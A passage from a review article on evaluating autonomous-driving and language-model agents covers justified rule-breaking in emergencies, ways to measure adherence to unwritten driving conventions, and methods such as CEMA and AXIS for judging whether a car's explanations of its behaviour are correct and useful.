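In one scenario, a fire broke out in a café, and the agents could escape faster by crossing a junction against a red light. With the language model GPT-4o, they broke the relevant traffic rules at 81% of the opportunities during the fire, but broke unrelated rules at only 2%. Agents far from the fire broke none. In another scenario, scripted characters jaywalked in front of agents who were 15 minutes late for a meeting. The agents copied them only 4% of the time, because lateness failed all three tests. When Yehia and colleagues removed the threshold, so that agents still judged legitimacy but were not bound by the answer, the copying rate rose to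 39%, and violations of unrelated rules during the fire rose from 2% to 21%.

These results come from five runs of each scenario with language models from 2024, in a simple town where the dangers were obvious. The standard also varies between agents, because the language model sets each agent's threshold from a description of its personality, and a risk-taking agent gets a lower threshold than a cautious one. That may be realistic for simulated people, but a regulator would be unlikely to let a car run more red lights because it had a reckless personality. Yehia and colleagues also count it as a success that agents obeyed traffic officers who told them to hold back during the fire 94% of the time, even though the agents had judged that breaking the rule was legitimate. Whether the agents were right to obey depends on what the officers knew, which the experiment did not vary.

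The three questions set a stricter standard than that of the experts who would overtake the cyclist. A passenger's meeting would not make overtaking necessary, and the experts' other reasons, such as comfort and traffic flow, would justify it only if following the cyclist caused real harm. Langley's hospital driver has a much better case, because the friend might die if the driver obeyed every red light. The difficult question is whether an ambulance could have arrived in time.

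### Hidden choices

All these methods turn moral disagreements into priorities, weights and thresholds, and critics object that this can hide the choices behind them. Suryana and colleagues cite Kirchmair and Paulo, who in 2023 criticised earlier ethical planning programs for not making clear how their designers chose ethical principles or resolved conflicts between them.

In one experiment by Censi and colleagues, two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and the car could not avoid hitting one of them. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake and so reduced the impact. Censi and colleagues then gave avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault priority over avoiding those caused by others. With this change, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it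 hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. This protected the car's owner from liability, but the car crashed at a higher speed and the impact was harder.

Defenders of explicit priorities reply that at least anyone can see this choice and object to it. A reader of the second rulebook can find the line that ranks fault above the severity of the crash. Helou and colleagues make a similar argument for their rulebook, whose verdicts are simple to explain because the worse drive is the one that breaks the more important rule. Suryana and colleagues add that a regulator could use their scores to examine a manufacturer's planned trajectories without access to its source code, and could infer which weights would have led to a given choice. This would only narrow the weights to a range, since many combinations favour the same trajectory.

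The reply is convincing for the order of priority, which people can read and debate without mathematical training, but weaker for the metrics. Few members of the public would notice that using a rate of 0.2 in two formulas equates a metre over the line with a second of waiting, although that choice affects how a car treats a cyclist. Designers could state such equivalences in plain words and report how far each one can change before the car chooses a different trajectory.

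## How can compliance with unwritten conventions be measured?

Most driving conventions are unwritten, so researchers cannot start from a legal text as they would for a rule checker. Before they can measure whether a car let someone merge when it should have, they must find out what local drivers consider proper. They can watch what drivers do or ask them what is right, but the results sometimes differ.

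### What drivers will do and what they ought to do

*Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by employees of the robotaxi company Waymo, applies the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's distinction between empirical and normative expectations to traffic. An empirical expectation is a belief that people will behave in a certain way, usually because they have done so before. A normative expectation is a belief that people ought to behave that way. It is also mutual, because each driver expects others to conform and believes that they expect the same in return.

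If nearly everyone drives at 60 km/h on a road with a limit of 50, a driver waiting to pull out of a side street should allow for cars doing 60, but may still think they ought to slow down. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues give speeding and drink-driving as examples of this gap between what people expect other drivers to do and what they think other drivers ought to do. The two expectations almost coincide for infant car seats, which 98.8% of American children under one were using in a 2021 survey. Sometimes there is no settled normative expectation. In a survey about hands-free phone calls at the wheel, 19% of respondents thought them dangerous and 42% supported a ban.

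Fraade-Blanar and colleagues define good driving as meeting a society's shared expectations of how drivers should behave, as far as is physically possible. These expectations include courtesy as well as safety, but a dangerous act is not good driving even if it is courteous. An example is braking sharply on a fast road to wave someone in.

Traffic recordings show only what drivers do, so a measure built from them captures empirical expectations. To measure normative expectations, researchers have to ask people what drivers should do or judge that themselves.

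### Resemblance to human driving

One simple approach is to measure how closely the agent's movements resemble a person's. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, list several such measures, including average displacement error. Another is dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time to line up two trajectories before comparing them.

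If two cars follow the same path onto a motorway at 20 metres per second, one a second after the other, their average displacement error is about 20 metres, but their distance after time warping is close to zero. Time warping is better for judging whether the agent steers like a person, but it can hide a breach of convention, because one second may determine whether the car cuts in front of a lorry or lets it pass.

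Some scores for human-likeness involve no human trajectory. In 2022, 53 teams entered a competition on SMARTS, a driving simulator from the Chinese company Huawei. Rasouli, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Driving SMARTS Competition at NeurIPS 2022*, define its "humanness" score as an average over all time steps of

obstacle term + jerk + (distance from lane centre / lane width)².

The formula gives lower, and therefore better, values to smooth, centred driving, which a machine can do better than a person. Its obstacle term depends on the distance to nearby objects. The formula also penalises a driver who brakes hard to avoid a child. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues warn of a similar problem with insurers that charge more for hard braking, since drivers often prevent collisions by braking hard.

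The next edition of the competition dropped the obstacle term. According to Huawei's *Source code for smarts.benchmark.driving_smarts.v2023.metric_formula_drive* (2023), the humanness error became the average of a comfort cost and a lane-centre cost, and made up a quarter of the total score. A car that moves over to give a wide lorry more room therefore gets a worse humanness score.

The competition included situations that call for courtesy. In one, described in the SMARTS documentation, a car joins a three-lane motorway and another must yield "appropriately" to it. None of the four scores (completion, time, humanness and rule violations) measures yielding directly. A car that does not make room loses points only if this causes a crash, a delay or a rough ride. The entrant's software controls both cars, so the test does not show how it treats cars it does not control. Humanness had little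 influence on the 2022 ranking because it only separated teams that had tied on both completion and time.

### Distance from what observers expect

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, compare the agent's plan with the plan an observer would expect. They call a plan explicable if it makes sense to the observer without explanation. A self-driving car might change lanes with a sharp, precisely calculated movement that is safe given its sensors, but a passenger may find it reckless. The method therefore uses one model of what the car can do and another of what people think it can and should do. A planning program generates the expected plans from the second model.

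Three distances then compare the car's plan with the closest expected one. The simplest is

action distance = 1 − (number of actions in both plans / number of actions in either plan).

Suppose people expect a car to signal left and then move left in three small steps. If the car moves first and signals afterwards, the action distance between the expected plan and the car's plan is 0, because both contain the same actions. A second distance compares the situation after each step, so it detects the late signal. A third compares how each action makes the next one possible.

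To link these distances to human judgement, Kulkarni and colleagues showed 20 licensed drivers simulations of 40 plans, four drivers to a plan. The drivers marked each action as explicable or not, and a plan's score was the share marked explicable. If a driver objected only to the late signal, the plan above would score 3/4. A random forest trained on these ratings accounted for about 90% of the variation in the scores. With only 40 plans, a flexible model can reach that figure partly by fitting quirks of the sample.

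A second experiment gives better evidence. The planner solved each of 13 new problems twice, once to find the most efficient plan and once to find an explicable plan, using the learned score as a guide. Ten people rated the results, and the explicable plan received the higher rating on all 13 problems. On seven of them, the car had to give up some efficiency to behave as people expected.

The study mixes expectations about what a car should do with expectations about what it will do. To model what people expect, Kulkarni and colleagues asked the 20 drivers what the car "should" do. At a four-way stop, for example, 15 said it should go when its turn came, and five said it should wait until the junction was clear. The method uses these judgements about proper conduct to predict what will seem strange. But the two kinds of expectation would differ on a road where everyone speeds, since a car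 doing 60 there would surprise nobody, even those who think it should do 50.

Opinions split 11 to 9 both on whether a car should signal when it drifts from the centre of its lane and on how strictly it should move over for a parked emergency vehicle. Kulkarni and colleagues left both questions out of the model, which is sensible for building a planner but removes the cases where the convention is disputed. The score also gives every action equal weight, so one rude manoeuvre matters less in a long plan than in a short one. A car that never lets anyone in is inconsiderate, but it can still be explicable if everybody has learned to expect this.

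### The cost to other drivers

Courtesy often means accepting a small loss to spare others a larger one. Some researchers measure this trade-off with social value orientation, a concept from psychology that describes how much weight a person gives to someone else's outcome relative to their own. They express it as an angle θ, where 0° means the person cares only about their own outcome, 45° means they care about both equally, and 90° means they care only about the other person's.

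*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) applies this to congestion. Each vehicle weights its own delay by cos θ and its marginal social cost by sin θ. The marginal social cost is the extra delay across the whole system when one more vehicle adopts a given strategy, such as changing lanes late.

Suppose a driver can save four seconds by pushing into a queue, which would delay each of six drivers behind by one second. For simplicity, this example counts only those six seconds as harm to others. At 30°, the driver's weighted saving is 4 × 0.87, or about 3.5, and the others' weighted delay is 6 × 0.5, or 3, so the driver pushes in. At 45°, the weighted saving is about 2.8 and the weighted delay 4.2, so the driver waits. The choice changes at about 34°, so an observer who sees the driver push in can infer an angle below that, provided that the driver knew the delays and cared about nothing else.

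*Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists this kind of inference from observed choices as one of several methods. The most common method is the ring measure, a questionnaire in which people choose between ways to divide money between themselves and someone else. With a questionnaire, researchers don't have to guess at motives from driving, but a person who shares money generously may still drive impatiently, and it is unclear what a driving agent's answers would mean.

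*SocialDriveGen* (2025) uses separate scales for concern for oneself and concern for others, arguing that a single angle confuses different motives. Reckless and selfish drivers both give others little weight, but a selfish driver cares a great deal about their own outcome, while a reckless driver cares little even about that and is more likely to crash. Because drivers usually cannot observe where others are going or why, the second scale covers only things a driver can infer, such as other people's safety and comfort.

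Delay also does not measure how much a violation bothers other people. Scarì and colleagues quote an earlier review's observation that discomfort comes from breaking a social rule rather than from coming too close. A car that jumps a queue may delay each person behind it by only a second and still make them angry.

### Ratings and live encounters

Human raters can take all these considerations into account at once. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used them for a Waymo dataset of 4,021 rare and difficult scenes. For each scored scene, experts rated three possible five-second trajectories from 0 to 10, and at least one had to receive more than 6. A planner's Rater Feedback Score depends on how closely its trajectory matches the ones the experts preferred. Unlike displacement error, this score can reward a good path that the recorded driver did not take. A planner can also score highly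 for leaving the road to avoid an emergency.

By October 2026, published planners had similar scores on this measure. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists SimWAM at 7.84 and FROST-Drive at 7.856 on the hidden test scenes, a gap too small to show which of them drives more acceptably. The score is also of limited use for studying conventions. It combines safety, law and manners, so a low rating does not show which of them the planner neglected. The scenes represent less than 0.03% of driving, whereas most customs govern ordinary traffic. And because the evaluation is open-loop, nobody in the scene responds to the planner's choice.

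Scarì and colleagues argue for testing driving software with people who have to share the road with it. In their case study, participants in a driving simulator met an automated car at a motorway merge, with encounters between two human drivers as the baseline. The study measured how safe the participants felt, how they judged the other car's behaviour, how much effort the encounter took, and whether the merge succeeded. The measures revealed differences in the drivers' experience that a count of successful merges would have missed.

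The framework also includes a test of whether a car's intentions are clear. Participants predict the car's next movement, state how confident they are, and later report whether its behaviour surprised them. Asking during the drive gives fresher answers but disturbs the driving. To measure manners, the framework borrows questionnaires designed for robots, with items such as whether the behaviour was socially appropriate. No standard questionnaire exists for encounters between human drivers and automated cars.

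Live tests are expensive, and most have been small. Scarì and colleagues describe an influential study with eight participants, and one of the most thorough studies, in which 24 participants each encountered the automated car only three times.

### Norms from a crossing game

In a larger study, *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to extract the norms themselves from human encounters. They had 96 people play a simple computer game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing point. Each player controls only speed, starts with 50 points and loses some whenever they accelerate or brake. Whoever crosses first gains 50 points. If they collide, the vehicle's player ends with −100 points and the pedestrian's with −150. Participants didn't know whether they were playing against a person or a program.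 The experiment produced 3,456 games between humans.

By comparing good games with bad ones, Yang and colleagues identified three principles of successful coordination. The first, outcome predictability, is that both players can tell early who will go first. A neural network estimates the probabilities of three outcomes (pedestrian first, vehicle first, collision), and the uncertainty at each moment is

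h = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The entropy over the three outcomes is 0 bits when one is certain and about 1.58 bits when all are equally likely. It fell quickly in the best games, but before collisions it stayed high until late.

The second principle, value alignment, uses social value orientation, which expresses a player's consideration for others as an angle. In successful games, the two players' angles added up to about 90°, meaning that one claimed priority and the other gave way. The sum was lower when both raced ahead and higher when both held back, so more courtesy is not always better. The angle is estimated from the players' speeds, so a player who slows down through inattention looks considerate.

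Under the third principle, advantage awareness, the player who is closer or faster usually goes first, and the other accepts it. The player controlling the vehicle also had an advantage because they lost less in a collision.

Yang and colleagues wrote these principles into the instructions for five language models. The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small networks to copy the decisions of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under four sets of instructions. Twenty-four new participants then played against the networks. When the instructions included the three principles, the combined score of network and human was nearly four times as high as when they gave a plain description of the game, and 12% higher than when they put avoiding collisions first. It was also 43% above the average for two humans.

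The 12% is probably the fairest measure of what the principles add. The pair loses 250 points for a single collision, so a strategy that crashes often has a very low average, and almost any careful strategy will score several times as much. Ratios are also hard to interpret when scores can be negative. Still, the human players earned more with this network than with any other, so it did not raise the total by lowering their scores.

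The three principles may not all be norms in the full sense. In the game, the vehicle tends to go first partly because the pedestrian has more to lose. That may describe how people behave when a car approaches, but many would say the driver ought to give way for that very reason. The game had no marked crossing or traffic law, and its scoring treated the two players' points as interchangeable. It is therefore better evidence about empirical expectations than about normative ones.

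### Testing an unstated norm

An agent may know a norm and still not apply it unless someone mentions it. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in 550 simulated scenes. The tasks are everyday ones, such as collecting a parcel or washing one's hands, and none involves driving. In every scene, the agent can reach its goal by either following or breaking a norm. For example, it can join the end of the queue for the parcel or walk straight to the front. The instruction states only the goal, and separate programs check whether the agent reached it and whether it followed the norm.

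Three language models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in 24.7%. They did both in 20.3%. A general reminder, such as one to follow social order, raised norm compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. In many of the failures, therefore, the models could follow the norm when prompted but did not apply it unprompted.

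In a further experiment, giving Gemini 3 Pro general norms from a large database raised compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%. Describing the relevant facts of the scene, without stating any rule, raised it to 67.1%. This suggests that the model had learned enough about manners but often failed to detect what made them relevant, such as a line of people already waiting.

The task closest to traffic was crossing a road on foot, where the models used the marked crossing in 37.3% of trials without a reminder and 38.7% when given the exact rule. These figures cannot be applied to a driving agent, which has different training and much less time to decide, but the same design could be used to test one. For example, a researcher could tell an agent to take a motorway exit with a long queue, say nothing about queueing, and record separately whether it takes the exit and whether it cuts in.

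### Bad habits and surprises

The main objection to learning conventions from human drivers is that an agent gets credit for copying their bad habits. Most of the motorway drivers whom Maierhofer and colleagues recorded broke at least one rule, and NAVSIM's extended score already doesn't penalise an agent for a violation that the human driver also committed. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues accept the objection, arguing that observed behaviour is a weak benchmark where violations are common.

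Defenders of imitation reply that unexpected behaviour is itself a hazard. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues note that conflicts typically begin when one road user surprises another, and describe a measure called Surprise that Waymo researchers use to study this. It compares a car's behaviour with what other road users would have predicted, or calculates how much each new observation changes their beliefs about what the car will do next. A car that suddenly brakes on a clear road scores high even if it breaks no law.

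This reply is a weaker argument for imitation than it may seem. On the road where everyone does 60, a car that brakes abruptly to 50 at the speed-limit sign surprises other drivers, but once it has held 50 for half a minute, those who have been watching it have adjusted their predictions. Drivers who come up behind it later may still misjudge its speed, but an agent can reduce that risk by slowing early and gradually, without adopting the habit of speeding.

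Researchers can also choose which humans to imitate. Waymo's NIEON model represents how a sober driver watching the road responds to an impending collision. Engineers fit it to recordings of real drivers like this, so it combines human data with a judgement about who drives properly. Selecting drivers this way works for reaction times, but it would not remove speeding from the data, since many sober, attentive drivers speed.

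Training an agent only on good examples can also make it perform worse. Yang and colleagues trained one network on only the most successful human games, and it did worse than networks trained on a wider range of games, probably because its training data didn't show how players recover from a bad start. None of the networks trained on human games matched the one based on explicit principles. A benchmark can still credit only good conduct, but an agent's training data may need to include bad conduct as well.

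Road users sometimes have good reasons to break traffic rules. In a survey of cyclists in Montreal, only 0.6% reported consistently obeying the law, and the most common reasons for breaking it were safety and being visible to drivers. Researchers therefore need to separate such cases from violations like speeding, rather than discard or keep every unlawful example. Recordings alone are not enough to do this, so researchers also have to ask road users why they broke a rule and whether others think it acceptable.

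### Local driving culture

Even a good measure of compliance with driving conventions may be valid only locally. Scarì and colleagues note that drivers in Germany customarily let others merge onto the motorway, while drivers elsewhere may not. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues similarly note that a lane change that seems aggressive in one region may be normal and even necessary in another. An agent trained to wait for a large gap could be polite in the first region but unable to change lanes in the second.

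Current benchmarks mostly cannot detect such differences. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that simulated road users are too uniform, without cultural differences or individual habits. Some studies also leave out indicators and brake lights, which drivers use to make requests and announce intentions. Waymo's rated dataset covers several cities but does not name them, so outside researchers cannot compare the ratings with local custom. Zhao and colleagues state that their norms are not culturally universal.

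A direct remedy would be to show drivers from several cities the same simulated merge and ask each group both what they expect the car to do and what it should do. If the groups disagree, the benchmark needs a separate standard for each city. If drivers within one city disagree, as Kulkarni's raters did about moving over for an emergency vehicle, there may be no convention to enforce, and an agent should not lose points for choosing either option. If drivers in a city agree on a custom that breaks the law, such as double parking in Boston, the rulebook should state whether law or custom takes priority.

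## How is the quality of an explanation judged?

Suppose a car moves into the left lane and gives its passenger this explanation: "The car changed lanes because the vehicle ahead was slowing down." Researchers judge such an explanation by four standards.

- Agreement with a reference text: the sentence matches what a human annotator wrote about the same scene.
- Correctness about the causes: the slowing vehicle really did lead the planner to change lanes.
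- Satisfaction of the listener: a passenger finds the sentence clear, complete and convincing.
- Usefulness: someone who has heard the sentence is better at predicting the car's behaviour, or at noticing when to take over.

A sentence can meet some of these standards and fail the others. If the planner actually moved left to prepare for a turn, a sentence that blames the slow vehicle is plausible but unfaithful. It would still agree with the reference if the annotator, who saw only the video, also blamed the vehicle. The passenger, however, would wrongly expect the car to stay in its lane on a clear road. A list of the costs that the planner calculated for each path could be correct but mean nothing to a passenger.

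Listeners also differ in how much detail they need. Omeiza's doctoral thesis, *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2022), describes the "Molly problem", a case devised by the International Telecommunication Union. An empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses the road alone, and nobody sees it happen. Investigators need a full account of what the car detected and which rules it applied. Omeiza argues that passengers need a simpler account that they can understand without training.

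### Scoring against a reference text

The oldest automatic scores count the words that a candidate explanation shares with a reference explanation. BLEU, designed for machine translation, measures the fraction of the candidate's words and short phrases that also appear in the reference. ROUGE measures the fraction of the reference that the candidate covers, and METEOR takes both fractions into account. CIDEr gives less weight to phrases that are common throughout the dataset.

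A fluent explanation that gives the wrong reason can score far higher on word overlap than a correct paraphrase. If the lane-change sentence above is the reference, replacing "ahead" with "behind" makes the reason wrong but keeps 10 of the 11 words and 8 of the 10 adjacent word pairs. "It moved left to avoid getting stuck behind a braking van" gives the right reason but shares no words with the reference.

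*LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared such scores with human judgement. Annotators rated 17 models' answers to questions about short driving videos, some of which asked why the car should act in a certain way. The rank correlation with the models' average human ratings was 0.84 for BLEU and 0.85 for CIDEr. It was 0.94 for GPT-4, which compared each answer with a human one, and 0.95 for Lingo-Judge, a small classifier trained on answers that people had marked as right or wrong.

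Those correlations make the word-counting scores look better than they are, because errors on individual answers partly cancel out in a model's average. On individual answers, Lingo-Judge matched the human verdict 95% of the time and GPT-4 about 91%. Neither is given the video. Lingo-Judge compares the model's answer with each of two human answers and keeps the higher mark, so it can only be as accurate as the annotators were. Marcu and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that ChatGPT-based scores can be high for elaborate, eloquent answers that are wrong.

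*DriveLM* (2023), a widely used set of questions about driving scenes, made a GPT-based score its main measure for questions about perception, prediction and planning. The benchmark's composite score, as *LMAD* (2025) sets it out, is

Final Score = 0.2 × accuracy + 0.4 × GPT score + 0.2 × language score + 0.2 × match.

Accuracy covers multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. The GPT score, which a language model assigns, covers mainly planning answers. The language score averages BLEU, ROUGE-L and CIDEr on perception answers, and the match term checks whether the evaluated model identified the important objects. A ten-point rise in the GPT score for planning answers raises the total by four points, as much as a twenty-point rise in accuracy. The language model's influence on the total is even larger than this, because the match term also includes a GPT score.

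The formula doesn't measure whether a planner acted on the reasons given. In *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2026) observe that separate research communities run the language and trajectory benchmarks, that their measures are incompatible, and that few methods report results on both. A high DriveLM score is therefore evidence that a model answers questions well, but the model may never have driven.

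### How reliable are language-model judges?

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, gave 12 vision-language models black images in place of the driving scenes and found that a model can score well without seeing the scene. GPT-4o's answers to planning questions scored 75.8 out of 100 with the real images and 73.2 with the black ones. Its score for predicting the car's own behaviour rose from 45.4 to 50.0. LLaVA-NeXT's planning score, however, fell from 45.3 to 27.6.

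The choice of GPT-3.5 as judge only partly explains why scores stayed the same without images. GPT-4o's accuracy on multiple-choice perception questions, which need no judge, was also about the same with images (59.0%) and without (59.5%). The questions often reveal the answer, such as by naming the camera that shows an object and its position in the image. Generic advice such as keeping a safe distance is also rarely wrong. Xie and colleagues found that scores distinguished the models better when the judge received a detailed marking scheme, the question and facts about the scene.

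Newer benchmarks use parts of this remedy. The judge in *WaymoQA* (2025) awards up to 50 points for factual correctness, 30 for completeness and 20 for clarity, and deducts points for invented objects. On planning questions, it gives the most weight to the final manoeuvre, so an answer that recommends the correct lane change but cites a real but irrelevant vehicle as the reason could still score well. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) gives its judge the images and the accident cause that experts identified, so the judge can compare the stated cause with the experts' finding.

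Direct checks of these judges on driving text have so far been small. For *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026), three researchers scored answers to "what if" questions from 0 to 10 without knowing which model had written them or how the language model GLM-4.7 had scored them. The study concludes that GLM-4.7 reliably approximates expert judgement, though it may favour some models. Three colleagues using the same marking criteria provide only a limited comparison, and they too judged the text without testing what any driving agent would do.

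Studies outside driving suggest that how reliably language models judge explanations depends on the quality being judged. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people and three language models assessed 24 explanations of software failures. The people and the models agreed closely on whether an explanation identified the cause and suggested a remedy, but the models passed about 90% of the explanations on brevity, while the people passed 58%. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) found that language models could tell that an explanation was better than none, but that their ratings often differed too much from people's for the models to replace human raters. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) adds that small changes to the input can completely alter a model's verdict.

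The evidence supports using a language model to check whether a text states an already established cause, but not to work out the cause from the text.

### CEMA: finding causes by simulation

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, establish causes by rerunning the decision. Their method, CEMA, explains the choices of IGP2, a planner that infers where other vehicles are going and searches through possible manoeuvres. In one scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the ego vehicle and slows down to turn right at a junction. The ego vehicle, which is going straight on, moves to the left lane, and a passenger asks why. CEMA works in four steps:

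1. It rolls the simulation back to a moment before the lane change.
2. It runs 100 alternative futures from that moment. In each one, the program randomly draws a destination and a path for every other vehicle, favouring those that the planner considers likely, and the planner chooses the ego vehicle's manoeuvres again.
3. It records whether the ego vehicle changed lanes in each future, what the other vehicles did, and how the drive turned out in travel time, comfort and collisions.
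4. It calculates which of these factors go together with the lane change.

The last step produces two kinds of explanation. To find the purpose of the lane change, CEMA compares average outcomes:

effect = average with the lane change − average without it.

If the trip takes 20 seconds on average in the futures with a lane change and 24 seconds in the others, the effect on travel time is −4 seconds. The explanation lists the outcome with the largest effect first. To find what prompted the manoeuvre, CEMA fits a logistic regression that predicts the lane change from yes-or-no facts such as "the other vehicle is slower than the ego vehicle". If the other vehicle slows down in 60 of the 100 futures, and the ego vehicle changes lanes in 54 of those but in only 4 of the other 40, the regression gives slowing a large weight.

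CEMA analyses the time before the lane change separately from the time during and after it. The other vehicle was faster than the ego vehicle when it cut in and slower afterwards, so an average over the whole period could hide both facts. A sentence generator then puts the results into words. In this scenario, the answer to "Why will you change lanes?" was "It will decrease the time to goal." When the passenger asked why, the reply was "Because vehicle 1 will be slower than us."

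A correlation across simulated futures is better evidence than one in recorded traffic, because the planner makes a new decision in every future. It is still weaker evidence than a test that changes one factor at a time. For example, a vehicle whose sampled goal is a right turn will both slow down and turn, so the regression may divide the credit between slowing and turning arbitrarily.

Gyevnar and colleagues checked CEMA against expert explanations of four scenarios from the earlier study that introduced IGP2. CEMA's causes matched the experts' in all four. They still matched when the researchers widened the road in the lane-change scenario and raised the number of vehicles to 20, which produced 180 possible factors, most of them irrelevant. The main causes also stayed the same with far fewer than 100 futures and with less accurate predictions of the other vehicles. The results are encouraging,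 but four scenarios and one planner are a narrow test, and the researchers themselves decided what counted as a match.

They also ran two surveys. In the first, 54 people watched animations of the scenarios and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. In the second, 200 others rated CEMA's explanations alongside the best human ones on a five-point scale. CEMA's explanations averaged about 3.3, and the human ones scored 0.16 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. When CEMA's explanations were not labelled as such, the gap was 0.22 and statistically significant. Participants who completed a trust questionnaire after reading the explanations reported slightly more trust than those who completed it before, but trust remained low. Several commented that they would prefer the car to drive more cautiously, and a better explanation cannot change how it drives.

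### AXIS: a language model that runs experiments

CEMA's simulator runs randomly sampled futures, whereas in its successor, AXIS, a language model chooses which futures to run. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, give the model four commands: add a vehicle, remove one, specify a different manoeuvre ("whatif"), or look up what a vehicle was doing at a given time ("what"). After each command, the simulator reruns the scene if necessary and a program turns the result into text. The language model then drafts an explanation and either issues another command or stops, for up to ten rounds. Finally, it writes an explanation based on everything it has found.

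AXIS's test scenarios include the car that cuts in and slows down. With the language model DeepSeek-R1, AXIS ran the scene once without the other vehicle's manoeuvre and once without the vehicle, and the ego vehicle stayed in its lane both times. With DeepSeek-V3, AXIS also simulated the ego vehicle staying in its lane behind the other one, where it had to slow down considerably. The resulting explanations gave the other vehicle as the cause and avoiding a conflict with it as the purpose. The explanation from the smaller Llama 70B was vaguer, suggesting that the ego vehicle had moved "to avoid a potential conflict" or make room.

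These are proper counterfactual tests because each run changes one thing, but the choice of change limits what a run can show. Removing the vehicle shows that it affected the planner, but not whether the planner reacted to the vehicle cutting in or slowing down. A run in which the vehicle cuts in and then keeps its speed would separate the two.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models in ten scenarios and used another language model, Claude 3.5, to evaluate the explanations. Claude rated how satisfying, complete, detailed and trustworthy each explanation seemed, and the study combined these ratings into a preference score. It also rated correctness by comparing each explanation with an expert's. It then used the explanation to predict a vehicle's destination and next action, choosing each from four options. The table shows each model's result without AXIS, then with it.

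| Language model | Preference (1–5) | Correctness (1–5) | Destination predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 70B | 2.81 → 2.36 | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.19 → 3.15 | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

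Correctness rose for all five models, but preference fell for three of them, so choosing explanations by preference alone would have rejected some of the more correct ones. More correct explanations were not always more useful either. With o4-mini, AXIS produced the most correct explanations in the table, but the evaluator predicted the next action hardly better with them than with no explanation (55% against 53%).

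The gains in correctness are probably overstated. AXIS drafted several explanations for each question, and the table uses the draft with the best combined score for preference and correctness. The language model alone had only one attempt. The comparison of prediction results is fairer because they were not used to select the drafts, but their standard errors are about ten percentage points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. No people rated the explanations. The evaluator often marked them down for omitting exact times and distances, which Gyevnár and colleagues suspect many people would find unnecessary.

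### Why both methods need a model of the agent

CEMA and AXIS both require rerunning the planner in altered scenes to find out what the car would have done. CEMA also needs probabilities for the other vehicles' behaviour. AXIS does not, but it needs a simulator that can override any vehicle's behaviour and let the others respond.

If researchers substitute an approximate model for the real planner, they find the causes of the approximate model's decisions. A manufacturer can therefore use these methods by rerunning its own planner, but an accident investigator with only the car's log would need access to the software or a very accurate copy. For a driving VLA, the simulator would also have to produce realistic camera images of each altered scene.

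### Do people prefer explanations in terms of purpose?

CEMA can answer the same question with a purpose (to arrive sooner) or with a mechanism (the other vehicle was slower). In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) investigated which kind of answer people prefer. In the first of two studies, 54 people watched animations of 14 driving scenarios. They described what a blue car did, explained why it chose those actions to reach its goal, explained what influenced it, and said what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. In the second study, 382 other people rated 986 of these texts, excluding the descriptions of what the car did.

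In one scenario, the car turns right and stops for two pedestrians. Raters gave an average of 4.8 out of 5 to the explanation that it acted to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe. The explanation "It just followed the directions" also refers to a purpose but scored only 2.06. Overall, raters scored purpose and mechanism explanations higher than counterfactual ones, by about 0.1 in the statistical model. Neither of the two was clearly better than the other.

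In a separate question, raters judged purpose, meaning how much each text referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. Purpose predicted their ratings of quality and trust better than any other feature, even for texts written in response to the other instructions. But the same people judged both purpose and quality, and someone who likes an explanation may rate it generously on everything. The 0.1 advantage is less open to this problem because it compares texts by the instructions their writers received. Telling the writers that the car was self-driving made no difference to the ratings.

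Length also raised the ratings, which is a concern when satisfaction is the main measure, because a program can easily produce longer text. The writers were interpreting an animation, so the study could not test whether an explanation accurately described a planner.

The low ratings for counterfactuals contrast with an earlier study of a simpler system, which Gyevnar and colleagues cite. Celar and Byrne studied a program that decides whether a person is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. People found counterfactual explanations of its decisions more satisfying than causal ones, and counterfactuals also helped them predict what the program would do. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people think of a self-driving car as an agent with goals, so a statement that it would not have stopped for an empty crossing leaves out what they want to know. Their study did not ask participants to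 predict the car's behaviour, so counterfactuals might still be better for that purpose.

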